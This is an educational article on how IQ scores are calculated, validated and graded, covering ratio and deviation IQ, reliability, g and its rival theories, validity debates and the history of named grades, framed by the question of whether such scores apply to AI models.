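# IQ scores and grades of intelligence, and whether they can apply to machines

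## How an IQ score is calculated

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a number that shows how a person's performance on a set of mental tasks compares with other people's. Someone who performs at the average for their age scores 100, and about two in three people score between 85 and 115. Psychologists use IQ tests to diagnose intellectual disability, track cognitive decline and help place children in schools. Test publishers label ranges of scores with terms such as "average" or "very high". AI models now take some of the same tests, and in July 2026 news reports gave one model an IQ of 136. The meaning such a score could have for a machine depends on how psychologists calculate scores for people.

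### Mental age and the ratio IQ

In 1904 the Paris school authorities wanted to find the children who could not follow ordinary lessons, but there was no agreed way to examine them. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon compiled a series of short tests and sorted them by the age at which ordinary children pass them. *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (Binet and Simon, 1915), an English translation of their 1911 manual, gives five tests for almost every age level. A three-year-old is asked to point to nose, eyes and mouth, a five-year-old to copy a square and count four pennies, an eight-year-old to count backwards from 20 to 0, and a twelve-year-old to define words such as "charity" and "justice".

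A child may fail some tests for one age and still pass some for a higher age, so Binet and Simon needed a counting rule. They took the highest age at which the child passed every test and added one year for every five tests passed above that age. A child who passes all the tests for age eight, three of those for nine and two of those for ten therefore has a mental age of 8 + 1 = 9. Binet and Simon acknowledged that this rule was a convention and that a different one would have given noticeably different results. They also acknowledged that they had based the standard on pupils of primary schools in the poorer districts of Paris. Pupils at a private school for the bourgeoisie were on average a year and a half ahead of that standard.

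Binet and Simon compared mental age with real age by subtraction, but a lag of two years is much more serious at five than at twelve. The German psychologist William Stern proposed division instead. Kovacs and Pléh (2023), in *William Stern*, quote his formula, mental age divided by chronological age, and American psychologists then multiplied the result by 100:

ratio IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ chronological age

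The five-year-old who is two years behind now gets 60, and the twelve-year-old who is two years behind gets 83. In *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, Elsbeth Stern (2017) gives the example of a six-year-old who does as well as the average eight-year-old and so has an IQ of 133.

The average ratio IQ among children is 100 because test makers adjust the tests to produce that average. When Lewis Terman and colleagues at Stanford University adapted the French scale for American children, they moved tests between age levels and rescored all their data three times. *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale* reports that they stopped when the median was close to 100 at every age from 4 to 14. A critic had argued that this constancy is therefore no evidence of how children develop, and William Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, agreed as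 far as group averages went.

The formula doesn't work for adults. Suppose a woman's test performance stops improving when she is 16, as the average person's roughly does. At 16 her IQ is 100 × 16 ÷ 16 = 100. If she gives the same answers at 32, her IQ is 50, and at 64 it is 25. Terman's solution was to treat everybody over 16 as if they were 16, so that a youth of 18 and a man of 60 who both have a mental age of 12 both get 75. That only works if 16 is the right age, and psychologists in the 1920s disagreed about it. *At what Age does Intelligence cease to Develop?* compares American group tests, which put the end of growth at 13 or 14, with the London psychologist Cyril Burt's finding that normal urban adults performed at about the level of his tests for 16-year-olds. With 14 as the divisor, a mental age of 12 gives an IQ of 86 instead of 75. Mental age also makes no sense for able adults.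 If the average 24-year-old does no better than the average 16-year-old, having "the mind of an average 24-year-old" doesn't indicate superior ability.

### The deviation IQ

The solution was to drop mental age and compare people with others their own age. Elsbeth Stern credits this step to a group of American psychologists led by Robert Yerkes. David Wechsler popularized it with the adult intelligence scale he published in 1939, and all the major IQ tests now use it. The comparison requires a norm group, the sample of people whose results determine how test performance converts to IQ points. It also requires the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. A deviation IQ is a score scaled so that the norm group's average is 100 and its standard deviation is 15.

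To build such a test, test makers first try out many items, which are individual questions or tasks. They record the proportion of people who answer each item correctly, which is the measure of difficulty that *Binet's Error* describes. They keep items ranging from those that nearly everyone passes to those that very few people pass.

Test makers next fix how examiners give and mark the test. Binet and Simon already told examiners to keep to the exact wording and never explain a question, though they could encourage the child as much as they liked. Even small differences in procedure can change the results. In the Stanford revision, nearly three quarters of four-year-olds could copy a square when they used a pencil and needed only one good drawing out of three. Earlier examiners, most of whom insisted on a pen, had placed the same task at age five.

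Test makers then give the test to the norm group. Pearson (2024), which publishes the current Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), collected its norms in 2023 and 2024 from a sample that matches the US census on five demographic variables. The scale covers ages 16 to 90. Test makers compare each person only with people of similar age, so they need enough people in every age band.

The arithmetic is short. A raw score is the number of points a person earns. Subtracting the mean of the person's age group and dividing by that group's standard deviation gives a z score, which is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

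z = (raw score − age-group mean) ÷ age-group standard deviation

IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose people in their early thirties average 40 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A 32-year-old who earns 64 points has a z score of 2.4 and an IQ of 136. Raw scores seldom follow a normal distribution closely, so publishers usually use ranks. They find the share of the age group that falls below a raw score, then assign the z score that has the same share of a normal distribution below it.

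If IQs follow a normal distribution, each one corresponds to a percentile, the percentage of the norm group that scores lower:

| IQ | z | Percentile | People who score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −2 | 2.3 | 43 in 44 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 84.1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 97.7 | 1 in 44 |
| 136 | 2.4 | 99.2 | 1 in 122 |

Few people score at the far ends of the scale. In an age band of 200 people, one or two should reach 136. About one person in 32,000 should reach 160, so no ordinary norm group has enough people at that level to check the conversion, and the score depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

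The standard deviation of 15 is also a convention. *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* notes that some scales use 16 or 24. A performance 2.4 standard deviations above average is 136 on a Wechsler scale, 138 on a scale with a standard deviation of 16 and 158 on one with 24. An IQ quoted without its scale is therefore hard to interpret.

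### What people do in a Wechsler test and a matrix test

A Wechsler test is a battery of separate subtests that an examiner gives to one person at a time. Each of the five main index scores combines the scores from two subtests. The right-hand column below shows the results of a sample examinee, a 70-year-old woman, from Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024).

| Index | What the person does | Sample score |
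|---|---|---|
| Verbal Comprehension | Explains how two things are alike; defines words | 124 |
| Visual Spatial | Copies patterns with coloured blocks; picks the pieces that make up a shape | 103 |
| Fluid Reasoning | Completes a grid of figures; works out which weights balance a scale | 105 |
| Working Memory | Repeats digits in ascending order; repeats the last few digits of a string | 97 |
| Processing Speed | Copies symbols from a key against the clock; scans rows for target symbols | 108 |

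Each subtest first yields a scaled score, which works like an IQ but with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The woman earned 31 raw points for the block patterns, which is a scaled score of 11 when she is compared with people her own age but 8 when she is compared with people aged 20 to 34. Those scores would be 105 and 90 on the IQ scale.

Seven of the ten subtests make up the full-scale IQ, the number people usually mean by "IQ". Her scores on those seven add up to 82, which the norm tables convert to an IQ of 111, at the 77th percentile. This single figure doesn't show that her verbal index is 27 points above her working memory index, a gap found in at most 5% of people at her level of ability.

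A matrix test is much narrower than the full Wechsler test. The best known is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John Raven published in 1938. Every item is a pattern or a grid of figures with one piece missing. The figures change by some rule along the rows and columns, and the person picks the missing piece from six or eight options. Items get harder as the test goes on. The test requires almost no language, and people can take it in groups without an examiner asking questions. The same kind of norm table converts the number of correct answers into an IQ, so a matrix test can also produce an IQ of 136. That score places someone at the 99th percentile for solving matrices, which is only one of the seven subtests in the full-scale Wechsler score. A matrix test doesn't measure vocabulary, memory for digits or copying speed.

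### Reliability and the margin of error

A person who took the same test on two different days would probably get two slightly different scores. Reliability is the consistency of a score across items, occasions or versions of a test, and psychologists express it as a coefficient r between 0 and 1. The usual theory treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error, where the true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions without practice or fatigue. On that account r is the share of the variation between people that comes from true scores, and the rest is error. The typical size of the error, in IQ points, is the standard error of measurement:

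SEM = 15√(1 − r)

With a reliability of r = 0.96, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 15 × √(1 − 0.96) = 3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 SEMs either way, so for a score of 72 it runs from roughly 66 to 78. This margin matters because the interval includes 70, a common cut-off in diagnosing intellectual disability.

For the full-scale IQ of 111, Pearson gives an SEM of 3.00 and an interval of 106 to 116. The index scores rest on fewer subtests and are less precise. Processing Speed has an SEM of 5.61, which implies a reliability of about 0.86. Some intervals are lopsided, such as the one around the verbal score of 124, which runs from 115 to 130. Pearson calculates the intervals from a related quantity, the standard error of estimation, which accounts for an unusually high score being more likely to contain good luck than bad. The same correction raises the intervals around low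 scores, and it would move the interval around 72 up by about a point.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) covers only the errors that went into the estimate of reliability (r). William Stern summarised American studies in which children retook the Stanford test. Their IQs changed by more than five points about as often as by less, and the chance of a 15-point change was one in twenty. Changing the test adds more variation. One child in the norming study of the Kaufman scale for children scored 90 on that scale, 95 on the Wechsler children's scale and 111 on the Woodcock–Johnson.

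### One factor, g and the CHC theory

Adding up vocabulary, block patterns and digit memory makes most sense if they have something in common. The simplest way to write that down is the one-factor model:

item score = intercept + loading × ability + error

An "item" here can be a single question or a whole subtest. The intercept is the expected score of someone of average ability. The loading, or factor loading, is how strongly the item reflects the underlying ability. If a vocabulary subtest has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 2.4, the model predicts a score of 12.4 for someone whose ability is one standard deviation above average. If that person scores 15, the other 2.6 points count as error, which includes luck and anything specific to vocabulary, such as a lifetime of reading. Researchers can't observe the ability directly, so they infer it and the loadings from the correlations between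 items. When every score has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that two subtests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Such correlations are positive across the whole range of mental tests, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In the sample report, seven subtests with a mean of 10 have an average total of 70, so the woman's 82 is 12 points above average. The norm tables convert her total to an IQ of 111, or 0.73 standard deviations above average, so the standard deviation of the total must be about 16. It would be about 8 if the subtests were uncorrelated and 21 if they were perfectly correlated, so the subtests must be positively correlated overall. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that one general factor, g, contributes to performance on all mental tests. Statistically, g is the single variable that best summarises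 the positive manifold, but the cause of these correlations is disputed. Kovacs and Pléh describe two ways of reading a full-scale IQ, either as an estimate of a general ability that every subtest draws on or simply as an average of several abilities.

One factor does not explain all the correlations, because vocabulary correlates more closely with general knowledge than with copying symbols. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which dates from 1999 and combines the work of three psychologists, therefore arranges abilities in layers, with g at the top, about ten broad abilities below it and some seventy narrow ones, such as spelling or induction, at the base. Raymond Cattell proposed two of the broad abilities in the 1940s: fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which is knowledge from education and experience. The five Wechsler indexes correspond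 fairly closely to CHC broad abilities. A matrix test mostly measures fluid reasoning.

### What the numbers can and cannot express

IQ is a way of ranking people. It has no natural zero, because an IQ of 0 would mean a performance 6⅔ standard deviations below average, not an absence of intelligence. Ratios between IQs are therefore meaningless, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. On a scale with a standard deviation of 24 instead of 15, the same two performances would score 164 and 52, and the first score would be more than three times the second.

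The scoring cannot show whether equal differences in IQ are equal differences in ability. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking 34% of the norm group, and going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%, but both steps are 15 points because of the formula. William Stern made the same objection to mental age. Year levels are equally spaced in calendar time, but he thought it "meaningless" to ask whether a child gains more, psychologically, between six and seven than between ten and eleven.

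## Evidence that IQ tests measure an ability in people

The formula for a deviation IQ works on any quantity that differs between people. A publisher could norm shoe sizes by age and report a highly reliable score that has nothing to do with intelligence. Psychologists therefore need other evidence that people with higher IQs have more of some mental ability. They call collecting this evidence validation, and they disagree about what it has to establish.

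### What validating a test means

Binet's scale first won acceptance because children's scores roughly matched their teachers' opinions. Psychologists later came to trust the test more than the teachers, as Cronbach and Meehl pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). If a child has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain that the child is stupid, a psychologist who finds no fault in the testing believes the score and looks for whatever is holding the child back or misleading the teachers. Similarly, people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of warmth, and later preferred the readings to that sense because they were more regular and fitted a theory of heat.

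Intelligence is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly, so there is no outside standard to check an IQ test against. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. For intelligence, the network might include the claims that scores rise through childhood, that different tests agree and that high scorers learn faster at school. If one of these predictions fails, either the test or the theory needs to change.

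Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to estimate how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the theory treats as irrelevant to creativity, and at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common. So at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is not creativity, and tentatively at least 36% is, which puts creativity's share between 36% and 84%. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers make such estimates, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

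Psychologists once treated content, prediction and constructs as separate types of validity. Samuel Messick wanted a single judgement based on all the evidence, including the social consequences of using a test. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) also describes two ways a score can mislead. The test can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or something irrelevant can raise or lower the score. For example, a poor reader may fail a science test because of its wording, and a musician may excel at a sight-reading exercise because she already knows the piece.

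The American Psychological Association (APA) and two other American bodies set out the profession's rules in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition, which a committee appointed in June 2024 is to revise, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A test can therefore be called valid only for a particular interpretation and use. For example, evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course doesn't justify using it to evaluate their teachers. Shepard (2016) defended this approach, arguing that because people always design tests for some purpose, they should validate them for particular uses.

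The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this definition, validity is a fact about the test and doesn't depend on what anyone currently knows. More correlations with other measures can't establish it, so researchers have to find out how the attribute produces the answers. The attribute need only cause differences in scores, however. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, argued that differences in a factor such as g may cause differences in test scores between people even if g plays no causal role inside any one of them.

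The two approaches lead to different conclusions about IQ. The network of correlations around IQ is among the strongest in psychology, but researchers still dispute what causes those correlations.

### Do different tests agree?

Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) compared results in school subjects with the ability to tell musical pitches apart. All the correlations in its best-known table were positive, from 0.40 between pitch discrimination and music to 0.83 between classics and French. A single factor reproduces the table quite well. For example, French has a loading of 0.88 on this factor and mathematics 0.75, so the predicted correlation between them is their product, 0.66, and Spearman observed 0.67. But the table covers only a few dozen boys at one English preparatory school.

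John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) drew on far more data than Spearman's study. Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and found the layered structure that the CHC theory later adopted. In batteries of human tests, the first component, which is closely related to g statistically, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to a review in Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

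Broad batteries rank people on g in much the same way, even when different publishers choose the subtests. *Just one g* (Wendy Johnson and colleagues, 2004) compared three batteries, 42 tests in all, taken by 436 adults in a Minnesota study of twins reared apart. The general factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99 or higher. *Still just 1 g* (Johnson and colleagues, 2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries that contained many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. All the correlations were at least 0.95, except those involving a battery of just four matrix-style tasks. The lowest of these was 0.77, so a matrix test on its own is a less dependable substitute for a broad battery.

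### Stability from childhood to old age

On 1 June 1932, 87,498 children in Scotland, almost all of those born in 1921, took the same group intelligence test at school. Decades later, the psychologist Ian Deary and his colleagues gave some of them the test again. *The Stability of Individual Differences in Mental Ability from Childhood to Old Age* (2000) reported a correlation of 0.63 between scores at 11 and 77 among 101 people. *The Stability of Intelligence From Age 11 to Age 90 Years* (2013) reported a correlation of 0.54 between scores at 11 and 90 among 106 people from another part of the country.

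People who survive to 90 and agree to be tested differ less in ability than the whole age group did at 11, which lowers the correlations. Correcting for this narrower range raises them to 0.73 and 0.67. Even with a correlation of 0.67, a person's score can change considerably. A child with an IQ of 120 has an expected IQ of 113 at age 90, with a 95% range from about 92 to 135.

The Scottish results rule out the idea that IQ scores mainly reflect a child's mood, teacher or health on the day of the test. But the stability of the scores doesn't identify the attribute being measured, since shoe size is stable in adults too.

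### Predicting results at school and at work

IQ scores predict school achievement better than they predict other outcomes. In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children who took reasoning tests at 11 and national examinations at 16. The general factor of the reasoning tests correlated at 0.81 with the general factor of the examinations. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) found an average correlation of 0.83 between the general factors of cognitive and school-achievement tests in two American test families, one with a sample of 4,969 people. Both figures compare tests with other tests, after a statistical model has removed measurement error. Teachers' grades also reflect effort and behaviour. In *Intelligence and School Grades* (2015), Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples with 105,185 participants and estimated the correlation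 between intelligence test scores and grades at 0.54.

School results are not a fully independent check on IQ tests. Binet designed his scale to find children who would struggle in class, and later publishers dropped tasks that had no relation to schoolwork. An IQ test that failed to predict school results would have gone out of use long ago. An outcome that nobody used to build the tests, such as job performance, is a better check.

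Studies of test scores and job performance need two statistical corrections, which greatly affect the estimated correlation. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.24 with supervisors' ratings. Ratings are unreliable, and if their reliability is 0.64, dividing by its square root raises the correlation to 0.30. Firms also have ratings only for the people they hired. If they hired the better scorers, employees differ less in ability than applicants did, which lowers the correlation. If applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as employees', the standard correction raises 0.30 to 0.43.

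Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimated the corrected correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that such estimates wrongly correct for range restriction, the narrower spread of test scores among people hired than among applicants. Most of the underlying studies had tested existing employees who had not been selected with the test, so there was usually little restriction to correct for. The paper's revised estimate was 0.31, below its estimate of 0.42 for structured interviews. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that the range of scores can also be restricted among existing employees, and that leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low. But Sackett and another group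 of colleagues (2024) analysed 113 studies from this century and found a correlation of only 0.22.

If IQ and the outcome both follow normal distributions, a correlation also gives the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people does better:

| Outcome | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations at 16 (general factors) | 0.81 | 80% |
| School grades | 0.54 | 68% |
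| Job performance, 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 67% |
| Job performance, 2022 estimate | 0.31 | 60% |
| Job performance, 2024 estimate | 0.22 | 57% |

The lower estimates weaken the case for using IQ in hiring more than they weaken the claim that IQ tests measure an ability, because performance at work also depends on experience, motivation and the quality of management.

### What extra schooling does to IQ

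People with more schooling have higher IQs, but brighter children also stay at school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, separated the two effects with 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Studies of people who had the same IQ in childhood but different amounts of later education found a gain of about 1.2 IQ points for each extra year. Studies of laws that forced a whole generation to stay at school longer found a gain of about 2.1 points a year. The largest estimate, about 5.2 points a year, came from comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling.

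The last two designs are close to natural experiments, so the evidence that schooling raises IQ scores is good. Whether it raises intelligence is harder to establish. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a change in score after coaching supports the test if the coaching also improves a pupil's intellectual work in school, and counts against it if the coaching improves only test-taking. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied the question in 1,091 Scots tested at 11 and again at about 70. In the best-fitting model, education had improved particular skills directly, with no effect on g, the general factor that gives a full-scale IQ much of its meaning. Those skills are still useful, but the result means that a full-scale IQ can rise without a rise in g.

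### Rival explanations of g

Krakauer uses "psychometric g" for the statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, and "psychological g" for a single capacity that causes those correlations. The evidence for psychometric g is overwhelming. There are at least four competing theories of it, and only one includes a psychological g.

Spearman thought of g as something like mental energy, and later writers proposed that it was the speed or efficiency of the brain. If g is a single cause of this kind, a change in it should shift performance on all tests, most of all on those with high g loadings. The Scottish findings on education don't fit that pattern, though a defender of this view can answer that schools teach skills without changing the underlying cause.

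The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that no common cause is necessary. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent elements, one test draws on a random 600 of them and another on a random 400. About 240 elements will serve both tests, and if each contributes equally, the expected correlation is 240 ÷ √(600 × 400) = 0.49. The general formula is

correlation = √p₁ × √p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of elements that the two tests use. This has exactly the same form as the one-factor model, with √p in place of the loading. Spearman's kind of table therefore can't tell the two theories apart. They differ over training: on Thomson's account, practice should improve other tests only as far as they use the same elements.

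Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains g as the result of abilities helping each other develop. Reading builds vocabulary, a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier, and better reasoning helps with reading. In the simplest version, each of two abilities ends up at the level it would reach alone plus a fraction M of the other ability. If the levels they would reach alone are uncorrelated and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2M ÷ (1 + M²), which is 0.55 when M is 0.3. The theory predicts that a person who is ahead in one ability will later gain more in another. Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice and found this pattern for vocabulary and reasoning. But Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training and found no convincing improvement on intelligence tests, although mutualism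 would suggest at least some.

According to process overlap theory (Kovacs and Conway, 2016), any test item requires several mental processes at once. Some are specific to words or shapes, while others, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, are needed on almost all tests. Weakness in one of these general processes limits performance on many tests, and strength in other processes can't make up for it. The theory therefore predicts higher g loadings for tests that rely heavily on attention and working memory, and stronger correlations between tests among less able people. Detterman and Daniel (1989) had already found stronger correlations in low-IQ groups.

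Psychologists haven't settled which of the four theories is right. This matters for Borsboom's definition of validity, because on the last three theories no single attribute called g causes the variation in scores. An IQ would then be an index, much as a price index summarises thousands of prices without causing any of them. Psychologists could still use it to compare people and make predictions, but they could not explain why someone solved a problem by citing her high g.

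### The main criticisms

Vocabulary and general-knowledge questions depend on what a person has had the chance to learn. Defenders reply that among people with similar opportunities, the size of a vocabulary reflects how well each person learns. This argument works within a fairly uniform population but fails for a recent immigrant or a child who has missed school. Replacing words with abstract figures helps less than one might expect. *More than just 1 g* discusses the puzzle that subtests with the most cultural content tend to have the highest g loadings, even though, among the broad abilities, fluid reasoning is closer to g than crystallised knowledge is. Publishers therefore can't get a purer measure of g simply by removing cultural content.

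Other critics object that the tests leave too much out. Robert Sternberg wanted to add creative and practical abilities, and Howard Gardner proposed several separate intelligences, including musical and bodily ones. Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006) gave 200 adults two tests for each of eight of Gardner's intelligences. The more cognitive ones, such as linguistic, spatial and logical ability, shared a strong general factor, while bodily and musical ability were much more weakly linked to it. So Gardner's list includes abilities that IQ tests don't measure, but several of his intelligences are less separate than he supposed. IQ tests cover reasoning, knowledge, memory and speed on short problems with known answers, so measuring intelligence in a broader sense requires additional measures.

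The Flynn effect, the large rise in test scores over the twentieth century named after the political scientist James Flynn, is the most awkward finding for defenders of the view that IQ tests measure an ability. British children's scores on Raven's matrices rose by 14 points between 1942 and 2008, and Dutch conscripts gained 21 points in 30 years on a similar test. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined data on nearly four million people and found that full-scale IQ rose by about 2.8 points a decade. Scores rose faster on fluid tests, which have the least school content, than on crystallised ones (4.1 points a decade against 2.1), the opposite of what better schooling alone would suggest. The rise has since slowed or reversed in some rich countries.

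Flynn pointed out in 1987 that, taken literally, Dutch conscripts' scores meant that the average conscript of 1952 had an IQ of 79 by the standards of 1982. Yet nobody had noticed a comparable leap in Dutch intellectual life. He concluded that the tests measure a kind of abstract problem-solving only weakly linked to intelligence. He later softened this view, arguing that modern schooling and work had accustomed people to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a modern person says that both are mammals, while someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits.

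The usual reply is that differences within a generation can have other causes than differences between generations. Two men conscripted in 1982 grew up with much the same schools, pictures and puzzles, so the gap between their scores can reflect ability even if the gap between them and their fathers largely doesn't. This is a fair defence of IQ as a ranking of contemporaries, but it means accepting that equal raw scores need not indicate equal intelligence in people with different backgrounds. Studies that compare generations item by item support this point. The effect also makes old norms misleading. If scores rise three points a decade, a person who would score 68 against current norms scores about 74 on a test with norms 20 years old, which is enough to cross the common cut-off for intellectual disability.

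### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence best supports using IQ tests to compare a person's general performance on mental tasks with that of people of the same age and a similar background, provided the test is broad and its norms are recent. This comparison helps clinicians diagnosing intellectual disability to distinguish general difficulty from a problem with one skill. They must also establish that the person has trouble with everyday life, because an IQ score alone doesn't show it. The Scottish studies offer some support for using IQ tests to measure cognitive decline, since a large drop from an earlier score is unusual enough to need an explanation.

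Schools can reasonably use IQ to identify children who may need more help or harder work. The link with later results is strong for large groups, but individual children often do better or worse than their scores predict, so schools shouldn't decide a child's future on a single score. The case for using IQ in hiring is weaker. An employer who fills hundreds of posts may benefit from a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, but it is little help in choosing between two applicants.

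The same evidence does not support treating IQ as a fixed inborn limit, because a year of school can change it. It also does not justify ranking people from different generations, or from societies with very different schooling, on one scale of intelligence.

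## Named grades of human intelligence

The 70-year-old woman in Pearson's sample report has an IQ of 111, which is in the "high average" range on Wechsler tests. Some of the names that publishers have given such ranges are older than IQ. Doctors and courts already had terms for people who could not look after themselves, and Lewis Terman drew on those terms when he named the score ranges of his Stanford scale in 1916.

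### From "genius" to "extremely high"

The table compares Terman's grades with those of three Wechsler tests: the original scale of 1939, the adult scale of 2008 (WAIS-IV) and the children's scale of 2014 (WISC-V). Terman's ranges refer to ratio IQs and the others to deviation IQs.

| Terman 1916 | Wechsler 1939 | WAIS-IV | WISC-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 140: "near" genius or genius | 128 and over: very superior | 130 and over: very superior | 130 and over: extremely high |
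| 120–140: very superior | 120–127: superior | 120–129: superior | 120–129: very high |
| 110–120: superior | 111–119: bright normal | 110–119: high average | 110–119: high average |
| 90–110: normal or average | 91–110: average | 90–109: average | 90–109: average |
| 80–90: dullness | 80–90: dull normal | 80–89: low average | 80–89: low average |
| 70–80: borderline deficiency | 66–79: borderline | 70–79: borderline | 70–79: very low |
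| Below 70: definite feeble-mindedness | 65 and below: defective | 69 and below: extremely low | 69 and below: extremely low |

"Genius" was the first of these names to be dropped. The word had meant outstanding achievement, which a child's test score cannot show, and research by Terman's own group made the label hard to defend. In 1921 Terman began to follow Californian schoolchildren with IQs above 140. When he retested 503 of them at high-school age, their scores had fallen by nine points on average, and some by 25 or more. Chance explains part of the fall, as in any group chosen for high scores. But many of the children no longer qualified as geniuses, though their parents thought they were as bright as ever. Terman's colleague Catherine Cox studied the lives of 300 eminent people and concluded in 1926 that persistence and opportunity mattered as well as intelligence.

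The 1937 revision of the Stanford scale classed everyone with an IQ of 140 or above as "very superior". In March 1937, Time magazine reported that Terman put little trust in stories of giant IQs such as 230. Two years later, Wechsler wrote that he was "rather hesitant about calling a person a genius" because of one test score. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman had tested as boys and turned away because their IQs were too low, later won Nobel Prizes in physics. The word "genius" still appears in headlines, lately about AI models, but no IQ test has used it as a grade since.

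The names at the bottom of the scale changed more slowly. As late as 1981, the Wechsler adult scale labelled scores of 69 and below "mentally retarded", a diagnosis that requires evidence an IQ test doesn't provide. The 1997 edition called the same scores "extremely low", which describes only the performance. For the same reason, the WISC-V uses "very low" instead of "borderline", which suggests that someone nearly has a disorder. Another publisher's test, the fifth edition of the Stanford–Binet (2003), still uses "gifted or very advanced" and "mildly impaired or delayed".

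### How often a grade changes

Terman admitted that the lines between his grades were arbitrary, and publishers still draw them in different places. On the Kaufman scale for children, the "average range" runs from 85 to 115 and covers about two thirds of children. On the Wechsler scales, "average" runs from 90 to 109 and covers half. An IQ of 87 is therefore average on the Kaufman scale but low average on the Wechsler scales.

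Scores also differ from test to test. The child in the Kaufman norming study who scored 90, 95 and 111 on three tests was average on the first two and high average on the third. Another child in the study scored 116, 124 and 102, which the three publishers call above average, superior and average. Alan Kaufman, who developed the scale with Nadeen Kaufman, published the results of twelve of the children. Seven of the twelve change grade from one test to another if the Wechsler ranges are applied to all three.

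Even on a single test, people near a boundary often change grade when they take it again. On a test with a reliability of 0.96, one score has a standard error of 3 points, but a retest adds a second error and tends to bring extreme scores back towards 100. For a first score X and a reliability r, the expected second score is 100 + r(X − 100), and second scores spread around it with a standard deviation of 15√(1 − r²), or 4.2 points here. If practice has no effect, the WAIS-IV grades give these results:

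| First score | Expected second score | Chance of a different grade |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 73.1 | 26% |
| 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 125 | 124 | 24% |
| 130 | 128.8 | 57% |
| 136 | 134.6 | 11% |

Someone who scores exactly 130 will probably drop out of the top grade on the next attempt. About 24% of all people would get a different grade if they retook the test, although it is among the most reliable in psychology.

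### Grades above 160

Many American school districts admit children to gifted programmes at an IQ of 130. In one widely quoted scheme, the education researcher Miraca Gross classes children as mildly gifted from 115, moderately from 130, highly from 145, exceptionally from 160 and profoundly from 180.

Very little evidence supports the top two levels. To include 100 people with IQs of 160 or more in a norm group, a publisher would have to test about 3.2 million people. A score of 180 should occur once in about 21 million people, which is about 16 people in the United States. Most current tests stop at 160. The errors are also larger at the top, as Terman pointed out in 1937, because a test has few items hard enough to separate very able people.

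Most reports of higher scores come from the ratio IQ, on which such scores are much more common. A six-year-old who performs like an average eleven-year-old has a ratio IQ of 183. Hollingworth, in *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet*, began with five such children and had found seven more by her death in 1939. If these had been deviation IQs, about six people of any age in the United States at that time would have been expected to score that high. The grade "profoundly gifted" comes from a version of the Stanford–Binet published in 1960 with norms from the 1930s. Nobody has established that children on either side of the 180 line differ in any lasting way.

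### Grades of disability

The psychologist Henry Goddard brought Binet's tests to the United States in 1908, when he was directing research at an institution for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey. American specialists soon used mental age to define three grades of adult. An "idiot" had a mental age below three, an "imbecile" one between three and seven, and a "moron" one between eight and twelve. Goddard coined "moron" from the Greek for "foolish". Doctors could already recognise people in the two lower grades, but many "morons" had never seemed disabled to a doctor before they took a test.

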